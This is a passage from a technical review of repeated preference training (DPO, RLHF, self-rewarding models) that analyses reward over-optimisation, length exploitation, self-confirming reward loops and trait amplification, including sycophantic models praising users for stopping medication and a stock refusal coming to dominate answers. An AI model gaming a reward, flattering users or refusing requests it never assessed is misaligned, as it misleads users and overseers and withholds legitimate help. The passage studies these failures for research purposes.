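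With β = 0.5 again, each round cubes the probabilities of the three answers in the worked example and rescales them. The helpful answer starts at 50% and rises to 66%, 88% and then 99.8%. If the harmful answer starts at 50% instead, and the helpful one at 40%, the harmful answer rises through the same percentages. The condition number falls from 2 to about 1 in both cases, so both runs are equally successful by the theorem's measure.

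So the theory shows that training converges to answers the model already favours. "Optimal" in its theorems means most likely under the model, and no true reward appears in them. The paper describes the early rounds as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". Such training produces good answers only if the starting model's most likely answer is already good, which is an extra assumption.

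It is also a stronger assumption than a model being good on average. A model could give useful answers 90% of the time, spread evenly over a thousand different wordings, and a single stock refusal the other 10%. Each useful wording would have a probability of 0.09%, so the refusal would be the most likely answer. One round of cubing would raise its probability from 10% to 99.9%. The refusal rate would look excellent, even though the request was never assessed for harm.

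A model that grades its answers against written criteria need not behave like this, because its grades can rank answers differently from its probabilities. For example, it could mark the stock refusal down for being unhelpful. Experiments are needed to test whether its grades instead favour its existing traits.

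## Experiments with preferences from outside the model

Experiments with outside labels suggest that repetition does the most damage when nobody corrects the labeller. When training keeps optimising against one fixed reward model, answer quality rises and then falls. With fresh, correct labels in every round, the fall gets smaller from one round to the next. Both findings come mainly from reinforcement learning. There is less direct evidence on repeated DPO, where the gains had nearly stopped by the third round but had not turned into losses. These experiments measured general answer quality, for example how good a summary is, and none used a safety metric such as attack success rate.

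### A simulated labeller

In the gold-reward simulation described earlier, Gao and colleagues used a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human-written answers, and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the PPO algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher.

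They measured distance from the starting model as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting model's average gold reward to zero. The gold reward then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it wears off (this β is unrelated to the one in DPO). In the reinforcement learning formula, the gold reward peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas after trying several, which would normally make a good fit weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and only then tested it up to n = 60,000.

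The gold reward held up better with larger proxies and with more labelled comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. It didn't raise the gold reward a policy could reach at a given distance, although according to the paper this result may depend on the settings.

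Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly means choosing lucky ones, and the real share of the apparent gain is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. The real gain is never negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in every training comparison, the proxy may learn that longer is always better. The policy can then write answers much longer than any in the comparisons, where the rule no longer holds.

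The simulation treats the gold reward as correct by definition, so it leaves out mistakes in the labels. Human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. A gold model trained on their choices learns to reward such answers, and the simulation counts that reward as real quality. In a safety version of this experiment, if the gold model overrated refusals, a policy that came to refuse every request would appear to improve steadily. The gold and proxy models also belonged to the same GPT-3 family, so they may have shared errors that people wouldn't make. The paper also cautions against extrapolating to policies capable enough to manipulate the reward model, which the tested policies were not.

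The formula also gives a prediction for repeated training. Suppose a developer covers the total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes $R_{\text{RL}}(d/k)$, and the total is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=R_{\text{RL}}(d)+\beta d\log k$$

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single run peaks at a gold reward of about 1.8 and has dropped to 0.8 by $d=10$. Four rounds that cover the same distance reach 6.3. In this calculation every round adds as much as the first, which seems too optimistic, and Gao and colleagues say that the result can only hold up to some maximum number of rounds. The result also doesn't apply to a developer who reuses the old reward model, because several rounds against an unchanged proxy are equivalent to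 a single run.

### One round of DPO at different strengths

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO shows the same rise and fall. They used three models from Pythia, an open family built for research, and trained them on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The models had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size with seven values of β and three losses, for a total of 63 combinations. The losses were DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops training on a pair once its margin reaches 1. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's summaries of 256 new posts with summaries written by people.

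This was a single round on fixed pairs. In theory, as the previous section showed, T rounds with an unchanged labeller are equivalent to one round at β/T, so runs with a smaller β roughly indicate what more rounds would do. The comparison is rough because these runs never sampled new answers from the changing policy and stopped after one pass through the data.

For all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then fell. IPO was less prone to this, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the difference between two neighbouring runs may mean little. The same rise and fall across many settings is more convincing evidence. It also appeared when the researchers trained a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness.

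The early peak in the loosely constrained runs came after about a quarter of the data, or roughly 180 steps of 128 pairs each. The learning rate was still rising for the first 150 steps, so the best checkpoint came soon after it reached its full value. The researchers evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later. For a developer running several rounds, one full pass through a round's pairs may already be too much.

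Rafailov and colleagues fitted the formula from the reinforcement learning experiments, $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, to their curves, with the GPT-4 win rate in place of the gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in $d$, the form found earlier for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore show that the win rate rises and then falls, but not which of the two laws DPO follows. The formula must also fail at large enough $d$, because it eventually gives a negative win rate, which is impossible.

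Smaller models did worse. At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from its reference and began to decline almost at once. Gao and colleagues found that a 6B policy and a 1.2B policy over-optimised by about the same amount, but they used a separate reward model and kept its size fixed as the policy grew. In DPO, the policy's own probabilities define the implicit reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Larger reward models were more robust to over-optimisation in the earlier experiments.

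An appendix to the DPO study suggests why a small β might do more harm. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In this analysis, the value of a token depends on the values of everything that could follow it, including continuations that never appear in the data. If $Q$ is the value of each possible next token, these values combine as

$$\beta\log\sum e^{Q/\beta}$$

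For a small β, this is close to the largest $Q$. A single continuation that the model overrates can then raise the value of every token leading up to it. The experiments didn't test this explanation directly.

Pair accuracy did not predict summary quality. With IPO, models with higher pair accuracy seemed to write slightly better summaries, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size. The loss was no more informative than the accuracy. A developer deciding when to end a round therefore has to look at answers the model writes.

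### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented shortcut in preference training. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO models' answers kept getting longer after win rates had stopped improving. In their own runs, length alone explained more of the variation in implicit reward in smaller models, and also when a strong penalty kept the policy close to the reference. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, relies on the simplest feature that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones.

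The usual correction subtracts a small amount from the reward for every token. If the corrected reward is $r-\alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the answer's length, repeating the derivation of DPO gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

where $m$ is the usual margin. When the preferred answer is the longer one, the length term accounts for part of the preference and the policy has less to learn from the pair. In the 2.8B runs, this correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the hump remained and may even have become more pronounced. The policy evidently had other features to exploit once length cost something.

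*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) seems at first to offer further evidence against length penalties. It tests many preference methods on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark gives a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates the win rate without GPT-4's bias towards long answers. Length-penalised DPO had a lower length-controlled win rate than plain DPO in all four set-ups (11.0% against 18.5% in one of them).

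Their printed formula has a minus sign where the derivation above gives a plus, so it would encourage longer answers. The results suggest the sign may also be wrong in the code. In the same set-up, the supposedly length-penalised model had a raw win rate of 15.2%, well above its length-controlled rate of 11.0%, which is typical of a model that writes long answers. Plain DPO had the opposite pattern, with 15.0% raw and 18.5% length-controlled. This comparison is therefore poor evidence about how well length penalties work.

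Repeated training could make a length bias worse. If a fixed labeller slightly prefers longer answers, each new round of on-policy training starts from a model that already writes longer ones, and the effect compounds, as it would with any constant error in the labels. Correcting for length at test time, as the length-controlled win rate does, removes the bias from the evaluation but not from the training data.

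### Four rounds with fresh labels

Gao and colleagues left multi-round training to future work. Wolf and colleagues later ran four full rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. A new proxy reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, learned from those labels. PPO then trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds, but the one that combined reset training with only the newest data had four. Although the models are tiny by current standards, one seed of one configuration took about 35 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

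In the first round, the gold reward collapsed to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar divergences under every method of handling the data, provided that each round restarted from the original model. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, but a little over-optimisation remained in every configuration after four rounds.

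Over-optimisation could have shrunk for two reasons, which the comparison of data strategies helps to separate. First, fresh pairs come from the optimised policy, so the new reward model is trained on correctly labelled examples of the kinds of answers that the previous one scored too highly. Second, the training data grows with each round if the developer keeps all of it.

Later rounds still avoided the collapse when the reward model was trained on only the newest 1,000 pairs, so fresh pairs help even when the amount of data doesn't grow. Sampling the same number of pairs from all earlier rounds did slightly better. Pooling all the pairs did best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and the paper attributes this to the larger training set.

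The size of that advantage may be partly specific to this set-up. A thousand comparisons is fewer than the roughly 2,000 that reward models needed before they learned much in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. That threshold came from different models and may not apply here. But if the first proxies were badly short of data, pooling would help more here than it would for a developer who collects 50,000 pairs per round.

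The gains became small after about three rounds. Wolf and colleagues connect this to the narrowing gap, since a proxy that nearly matches the gold model has few errors left to correct. Reset training probably contributes too. Every round starts from the same policy and runs for the same 6,000 steps, so a slightly better reward model can only change the result slightly. These gains are very different from the prediction that each round adds as much as the first, but that prediction assumed that the distances add up across rounds, which reset training prevents.

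Average rewards can hide differences between the proxy and gold rewards on the few highest-scoring answers, which matter most in optimisation. The researchers therefore also rescaled both rewards to the same mean and variance and compared their whole distributions. In every round, the distributions initially grew closer, then moved apart at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first round. This comparison can still miss differences, because two reward models could produce identical distributions of scores while giving the high scores to different answers.

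Combining the reward models from different rounds helped less than combining the data. With 70M reward models, averaging their scores or their weights was not clearly better than using only the newest one. With 160M models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score from any of the reward models did nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round. This suggests that older reward models are worth keeping only if they are reasonably good.

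### Starting again or carrying on

Reset training was safer than continual training in these experiments. The fair comparison is with the reset configuration that also sampled equally from all rounds, because the pooled configuration had more data. That reset configuration improved in every round, whereas the continually trained policy over-optimised in the first two rounds and its mean gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth.

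Wolf and colleagues attribute the policy's failure to recover, even though the reward model had improved in the meantime, to a loss of variety. Long optimisation concentrates the policy on fewer and fewer answers. PPO learns from differences between the answers that the policy samples, so if these are nearly all alike, even an accurate reward model gives it little to learn from. The worked example in the previous section showed an extreme case, in which the helpful answer almost vanished.

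These continual runs are also the closest available test of the multi-round formula from Gao and colleagues, because each round continues from where the last one ended. The formula predicted steady gains, but the policy stopped improving. The formula's assumptions seem to fail when a round goes past its own peak, which every 6,000-step round could do. Shorter rounds might have given a better result.

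The compromise, which starts each round partway back towards the previous starting point, improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had over-optimised badly did not recover. It worked better with the 160M reward model, and the researchers suspect that it could match or overtake reset training after more rounds. That is plausible, but four rounds are too few to tell.

The configurations also differed in their KL penalty, but this can hardly have affected the results. The penalty applied to divergence from the original model in reset runs, and from the interpolated model in runs that started there. It was only 0.0001 per unit of KL divergence, so a policy at a divergence of 200 lost 0.02 units of reward. The starting point must therefore account for nearly all of the effect.

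### What should carry over to DPO

The study by Wolf and colleagues used PPO, with new labels from the gold model in every round. Repeated DPO with careful human labelling would resemble this. The common version of repeated DPO uses the same reward model to label every round, so it lacks the new gold labels that reduced over-optimisation in the study. It is closest to the study's first round, where PPO continued against an unchanged proxy until the gold reward collapsed. The finding that more rounds mean less over-optimisation should therefore apply to DPO only if the labeller judges the new answers correctly or improves between rounds.

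The diminishing returns probably carry over from RLHF, because correcting errors becomes less valuable as they become rarer. The figure of three rounds probably doesn't carry over, because it depends on the size of the rounds and on the models. Wolf and colleagues justify their small 410M policy partly by the finding that policy size hardly affected over-optimisation. That is reasonable for RLHF, but policy size did matter in DPO, so their results are a weaker guide there.

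The loss of variety should carry over as well, since the problem it causes is not specific to PPO. If the policy's samples are nearly identical, the labeller's choice between them depends on trivial differences, which training then amplifies.

What a developer should do with old pairs is less clear. In RLHF, old pairs train only the reward model, which can then score any answer the policy writes, but in DPO they train the policy directly. If reset training uses only the newest pairs, the original model may give all of their answers low probability, because the previous round's model wrote them. In the toy experiment by Yan and colleagues, more probability leaked to unlabelled answers when the pairs started out unlikely. Pooling would at least include the first round's pairs, which the original model wrote. The case for combining reset training with pooled data therefore seems even stronger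 in DPO than in RLHF, but this is an inference from separate experiments and needs a direct test.

There is also a theoretical reason why DPO might converge more easily. Wolf and colleagues refer to a theorem under which repeated retraining converges to a stable reward model. One of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers, and PPO generally violates this. For DPO's exact solution, changing every reward by at most ε changes the odds between two answers by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon/\beta}$, so a larger β keeps the change smaller. With ε = 0.05, the maximum factor is 1.2 at β = 0.5 and 2.7 at β = 0.1. But the theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and a stable reward model can still be wrong.

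### Three rounds of DPO with a fixed judge

Rashidinejad and Tian ran three rounds of standard repeated DPO, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They divided the prompts of UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 entries, into three parts. In the one-round version of this set-up, the model writes five answers to each prompt, and a reward model called Armo scores them to determine the best and the worst. The three-round version extends this recipe. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by GPT-4. The last row is a separate run that used all the prompts in a single round.

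| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.4% | 32.4% | 23.0% |
| DPO, round 1 | 40.0% | 38.6% | 31.6% |
| DPO, round 2 | 42.2% | 40.7% | 37.8% |
| DPO, round 3 | 42.4% | 40.8% | 38.8% |
| DPO, one round on all prompts | 44.2% | 43.6% | 38.4% |

The length-controlled win rate rose by 6.6 points in the first round, 2.1 in the second and 0.2 in the third. The Arena-Hard score flattened a little later, with gains of 8.6, 6.2 and 1.0. GPT-4 was not the labeller, so these scores are fairly independent of the training signal. The table has no error bars, and a change of 0.2 points is surely within the noise, as are small declines. For example, XPO, a variant of DPO in the same comparison, lost 0.6 points on Arena-Hard in its third round while gaining 1.1 on AlpacaEval.

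Longer responses don't explain the gains. If they did, the raw win rate would have risen faster than the length-controlled one. Between the first and third rounds, the raw rate rose by 2.2 points and the length-controlled rate by 2.4.

In the last row, three rounds, each on a third of the prompts, did no better on AlpacaEval than a single round on all of them, and about equally well on Arena-Hard. Llama 3 8B Instruct had also written the pairs for the single round, so those were on-policy at the start. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers tuned the one-round run's settings separately and let it make up to three passes through the data. Still, it gives no sign that refreshing the answers twice helped here.

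We can't tell whether the flat third round reflects over-optimisation, because the table leaves out Armo's scores and so doesn't show whether the proxy kept rising. Flattening is mathematically expected if the labeller was unchanged and the original model remained the reference, but it would be more worrying if the reference changed with each round. The description of the runs doesn't specify which reference was used.

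POWER-DL, the method that Rashidinejad and Tian propose, went from 41.4% to 43.5% and then 46.6% on the length-controlled measure, so higher scores were possible on this benchmark. The method drops the reference model, adjusts for length, adds a term that raises the probability of the preferred answer, and gradually softens labels so that poorly supported pairs stop influencing the policy. Without the softened labels, its one-round score on all prompts was 46.9%, compared with 49.0% for the full method, so softening accounts for only part of its advantage over DPO. The third-round gain suggests that DPO's plateau comes from how it uses the pairs, and that the pairs still contained useful information.

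The researchers designed the softening for labels that are wrong by chance. If one answer has one more unit of reward than another, a Bradley-Terry labeller picks the worse one about 27% of the time. When an answer appears in only one or two pairs, a wrong label can make a poor answer look good or a good one look bad. The researchers prove that DPO and several of its relatives can lose a fixed amount of true reward in this way with a probability of about 10%, even when the policy stays close to its starting model. But Armo always gives the same answer the same score, so its mistakes are systematic. Softening therefore has the same limitation here as the guarantees in the previous section.

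A win rate is also a narrow measure of quality. In a one-round experiment with Llama 3 8B and existing human-rated pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 8.0% to 18.5%, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 37.1% to 32.5%. SimPO, which drops the reference model, reached a win rate of 25.4%, and its accuracy fell to 23.4%. When the researchers started from the stronger Instruct model and used pairs of its own responses, DPO raised both scores. The on-policy pairs may have helped, but so may the better starting model. In another experiment, DPO improved the mathematics score even with existing pairs.

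The paper's results on such tasks are hard to trust for the set-up used in the three-round runs. All eight scores for one-round DPO match those for a different method on a different dataset, which looks like a copying error. A developer who repeats DPO would want these scores after every round, since a skill can keep getting worse while the win rate stays flat.

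## Experiments in which the model supplies its own preferences

Models that judge their own answers have improved over two or three rounds of DPO, after which the gains stopped. None of these experiments measured safety. Another study tracked unwanted traits through repeated DPO and found that they can grow steadily, but it always labelled the newer model's answer as the preferred one instead of having a judge choose. The clearest evidence of how self-judgement goes wrong comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where researchers can check the answers.

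### A model that grades its own answers

A reward model normally stays frozen while the policy improves. Yuan and colleagues wanted a labeller that would improve along with it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from the Open Assistant dataset and on 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. This produced a first model, M1. Each round then went as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones.
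2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer three times out of five, and the researchers average the grades.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the current model on these pairs, with β = 0.1.

If the four averages were 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and 2.3, the first and last answers would form the pair and the other two would not be used. The first round of DPO turned M1 into M2 with 3,964 pairs, and the second turned M2 into M3 with 6,942. Supervised fine-tuning produced M1, so the paper's three "iterations" include only two rounds of DPO.

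The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval rose from 9.9% for M1 to 15.4% for M2 and 20.4% for M3. The average answer length also rose, from 1,092 to 1,552 and then 2,552. The win rates are not adjusted for length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. In their own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, the later models again did better. This is some reassurance that the answers improved, though people may also prefer longer answers.

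*Self-Rewarding Language Models* tested the model's judgement by having it grade human-written answers that people had already ranked. Before training on any grading examples, the fine-tuned model put 65.1% of pairs in the same order as people did. Training on those examples raised agreement to 78.7% (M1), a gain of 13.6 points. The two self-rewarding rounds raised it to 80.4% (M2) and then 81.7% (M3), a combined gain of 3 points, part of which may be noise because the evaluation used only 541 examples.

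A bigger problem is that people wrote the test answers. In training, the model grades its own answers, which change every round. Gao and colleagues found that reward models fail mainly on answers unlike those they learned from, and a fixed set of human answers can't reveal that failure.

Despite its name, the loop also relied on an outside judge. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the model's answers with those from the previous checkpoint, and the researchers used these comparisons to decide when to stop. This limited how far each round could go, and we don't know what would have happened without it.

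Yuan and colleagues did no safety evaluation. They suggest that a model whose judgement improves could learn to catch harder safety problems in later rounds, but they leave this to future work, as well as whether reward hacking can occur in their set-up. The grading prompt would need to change before this could work, because it awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Taken literally, these criteria would give detailed lock-picking instructions a higher score than a refusal.

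### Two attempts to improve the judge

If most answers are good, many of them will get 4 out of 5, and the grades won't distinguish between them. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced the grading prompt with the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has had one round of DPO on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the preference labels. The model writes 16 answers per prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit reward form a preference pair for another round of DPO, with the latest model as reference.

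In the ideal case, this procedure has a simple consequence. The judge in each round measures how the previous round changed the model. Putting that reward into the exact solution for DPO gives

$$\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{t-1}(y)}$$

so every round repeats the step before it. After $T$ rounds, the model is where the original preference data would have taken it with β divided by $T+1$. Any bias in that first round accumulates at the same rate as the useful part. That is still much slower than the drift in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*.

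DICE departs from this ideal in two ways, and one of them, a correction for length, matters a great deal. Without it, the implicit reward chose winners that were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Chen and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward and tuned it until the average difference nearly vanished. The table shows the effect on Zephyr 7B in the first round, when the model trained only on its own pairs.

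| Length penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Before DICE | 12.7% | – |
| None | 13.3% | 2,570 |
| Tuned | 18.9% | 2,109 |
| Twice the tuned value | 14.4% | 876 |

Without the penalty, nearly all of the improvement disappears. But answers still get longer with the penalty in place. Over two rounds, a Llama 3 8B model's raw win rate rose by 15.5 points and its length-controlled win rate by 9.4, as one would expect if longer answers still contributed to the raw win rate.

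The second departure is replay. Half of each round's pairs come from the original UltraFeedback data, to keep the model from reinforcing its own beliefs and forgetting what it learned earlier. In Zephyr's first round, this hardly changed the length-controlled win rate (19.0%, against 18.9% without replay), but over two rounds an equal mixture did best. When Zephyr trained for two more rounds on the original pairs alone, its win rate fell to about 5%, well below where it had started, though Llama 3 didn't have this problem.

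Chen and colleagues also compared DICE with prompting the model to grade its own answers. On Zephyr, the AlpacaEval win rate with prompted self-grading fell from 15.4% in the first round to 14.1% in the second, while with DICE it rose from 19.0% to 20.7%. On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback data. So the model judged its own output fairly well, at least by GPT-4o's standards and near the start of the process. Chen and colleagues tuned β for each method on AlpacaEval, so all of the win rates are probably somewhat too high.

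A model trained in this way provides two ways to compare answers, its response to a grading prompt and its implicit reward. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two agree in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They repeated the self-rewarding procedure on Mistral 7B for three rounds and found that the two methods preferred different answers in about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance. On newly generated pairs, disagreement rose from 49.5% to 52.5% over the three rounds.

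On pairs the model has already trained on, the implicit reward mostly reproduces the old labels, so disagreement means the current grader would contradict the previous one. Such disagreements were almost as common. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the grader may have improved since it produced the old labels, or that it was never reliable. Disagreement near 50% after every round seems to fit the second explanation better, since a steadily improving grader should agree with its earlier labels more often than that. The result comes from a 7B model, and the 70B model of Yuan and colleagues may well have been more consistent.

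Their remedy adds a loss that trains the two judges to agree, and uses a pair for DPO only if both prefer the same answer. They report a 14% improvement in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. The filter should remove noisy labels, but it can't remove errors that both judges share. Both judges are the same network, and the extra loss has trained them to agree. For example, if the model has learned to treat any mention of locks as suspicious, both judges may mark down a helpful answer about replacing a lock.

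### When a confident mistake earns a reward

In mathematics, researchers can compare a model's judgement with the correct answer. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies models that reward themselves during reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers and favours those with above-average rewards. In the simplest version, the model answers a question several times, and every answer that matches the majority gets a reward of 1.

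Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and ten of the answers agree. If those ten are right, all 16 rewards are correct. If they are wrong and four of the others are right, the ten get 1 and the four get 0, so 14 of the 16 rewards are mistaken. The more confident the model is in a mistake, the more rewards are wrong and the more strongly training reinforces the mistake. Tan and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop.

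Setting each answer's reward to its frequency reduces the problem. The ten wrong answers would each get a reward of 0.625 and the four right ones 0.25. The average error would fall from 0.875 to about 0.59, but the wrong answer would still get the highest reward.

In a separate test with artificial errors, Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of error fixed and varied whether the errors rewarded wrong answers or failed to reward right ones. Rewarding wrong answers did more damage because it pushes the model towards something false, whereas a missed reward weakens a useful update. In self-rewarded training, most of the errors were rewards for wrong answers, and they accumulated as training went on.

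Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with different sources of reward. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Answer frequency | 27.1% | 31.6% |
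| The model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Two models combined | 37.5% | 52.8% |

When the model judged its own answers, accuracy fell to about half its starting level. Using a majority vote instead raised accuracy, but the model then solved fewer problems when given eight attempts at each. It had become more consistent on problems it could usually solve, but no longer solved some that it used to solve occasionally. This is close to what the theory of self-rewarding training predicts, which is that the answers a model already favours displace the others.

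The last row shows the remedy that Tan and colleagues propose, in which two copies of the model train on different questions and their combined answers determine the rewards. This closes most of the gap to training with correct answers. It helped even though both were copies of the same model, presumably because they made different mistakes.

These numbers don't transfer directly to DPO, but the mechanism could. A DPO pair always has a preferred answer, even if every sampled answer was bad, so a model that judges its own answers can mark a mistake as preferred in any round. Open-ended questions also have no majority answer to count, which leaves only self-judging, the method with the worst results in the table.

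### Training a model on its own habits

Suppose a model is a little too flattering, and its developer trains the next model on what it writes. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether such a habit grows. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) They planted seven traits, one at a time, using small sets of examples:

- bliss, a mystical and gushing tone
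- misalignment, based on examples of risky financial advice
- hopelessness
- superstitious faith in luck
- sycophancy
- pessimism about the shares of the chip company NVIDIA
- misanthropy

The resulting seed model wrote new training data, the next model trained on that data, and the cycle repeated. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. A run counted as amplification if the trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any cycle from the fourth onwards.

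In two of the three training methods, the model only imitated its predecessor, learning either from its predecessor's answers to users or from free-form documents the predecessor had written. Each cycle normally restarted from the original model. With both methods, the trait usually faded or stayed level. The document experiments covered three traits and four models, and the trait grew stronger in 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment.

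That is 4.4%, but it doesn't estimate the chance of amplification in practice, because the trials cover a grid of settings that the researchers chose. A single high score in a late cycle is enough to meet the threshold, even if the trait fades afterwards. A seed model that already scores above 85 can never meet it, because the scale ends at 100.

When models imitated chat answers, amplification was fragile where it occurred. In one case, 24 seed examples of faith in luck led to amplification and 26 led to decay. When Roe and colleagues repeated the 170 amplified chat runs with new random seeds, 43 amplified again, but only one did when they also retrained the seed model. The second figure understates how often amplification occurs, because many retrained seed models had little to amplify. For hopelessness and sycophancy, two examples more or fewer determined whether the seed model picked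 up the trait at all.

### Continual DPO and a built-in direction

Roe and colleagues got a different result with DPO, which they tested on four of the traits in one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. After a seed round with 100 preference pairs, each cycle used between 40 and 160. The preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected answer from the original. In continual training, each cycle started from the latest model and also used it as the reference. Under this setup, faith in luck grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. In reset training, the traits hardly grew.

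The newer model's answer was always marked as preferred, and nobody compared the answers or judged whether more superstition was better. Each round was therefore almost guaranteed to push the policy further from the original in the direction it had already moved. Roe and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the set-up as a stylised case in which users consistently prefer the most recent model. They add that real users may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme. The trait still grew when they took the rejected answers from the model two cycles back instead of the original, because the newer model's answer was still always marked as preferred.

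The mathematics raises a question about the reset result. If pairs are unlimited and the preferred answers come from $\pi_{j-1}$ and the rejected ones from the original model $\pi_0$, the DPO loss is lowest at

$$\pi_j\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In reset training the reference is $\pi_0$, so at β = 1 the new model would be an exact copy of the previous one. At β = 0.1, its log-probabilities would differ from the original model's by ten times as much as the previous model's did, apart from normalisation. In continual training, the factor at the same β would be 11. Since Roe and colleagues used values of β between 0.025 and 0.4, fully converged training should have amplified the traits in both cases.

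The likely explanation is that no cycle came close to convergence. The model saw each of its few pairs once, at a low learning rate, and trait scores barely moved in the first cycles even in continual training. Continual training accumulates these small changes, while reset training discards them. With 600 pairs per cycle and a constant learning rate, Roe and colleagues saw a slight rise under reset training, but it stopped after the second cycle. Higher learning rates mostly produced incoherent models. Reset training therefore gave protection in a moderate test, and a developer with 50,000 pairs per round shouldn't assume it would do the same there.

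Roe and colleagues describe the loss of coherence as a natural deterrent. In one run that imitated chat answers, the model with the highest score for faith in luck wrote almost nothing but emojis, and nobody would deploy it. The deterrent is weaker for DPO, where coherence scores mostly stayed high while sentences became very short and repetitive. GPT-4o-mini seems to have either missed this change or not penalised it. The variety of likely next words at first increased along with the trait, so the model didn't simply collapse onto one answer. Even in the imitation runs, some sycophantic models remained fluent while praising users for stopping their medication.

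The scoring limits what these results can show. Each trait had 12 test prompts, and one inexpensive AI judge scored both the trait and coherence. For NVIDIA pessimism, the prompts didn't mention NVIDIA and the judge scored general caution, so the five amplified cases show that the models became more cautious but provide little evidence about their opinions of the company.

### A collapse despite an outside grader

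Training can also fail when the reward does not come from the model itself. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on programming problems. An automatic grader gave each program they wrote a reward of 1 or 0. Lin used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes rewarded answers more likely.

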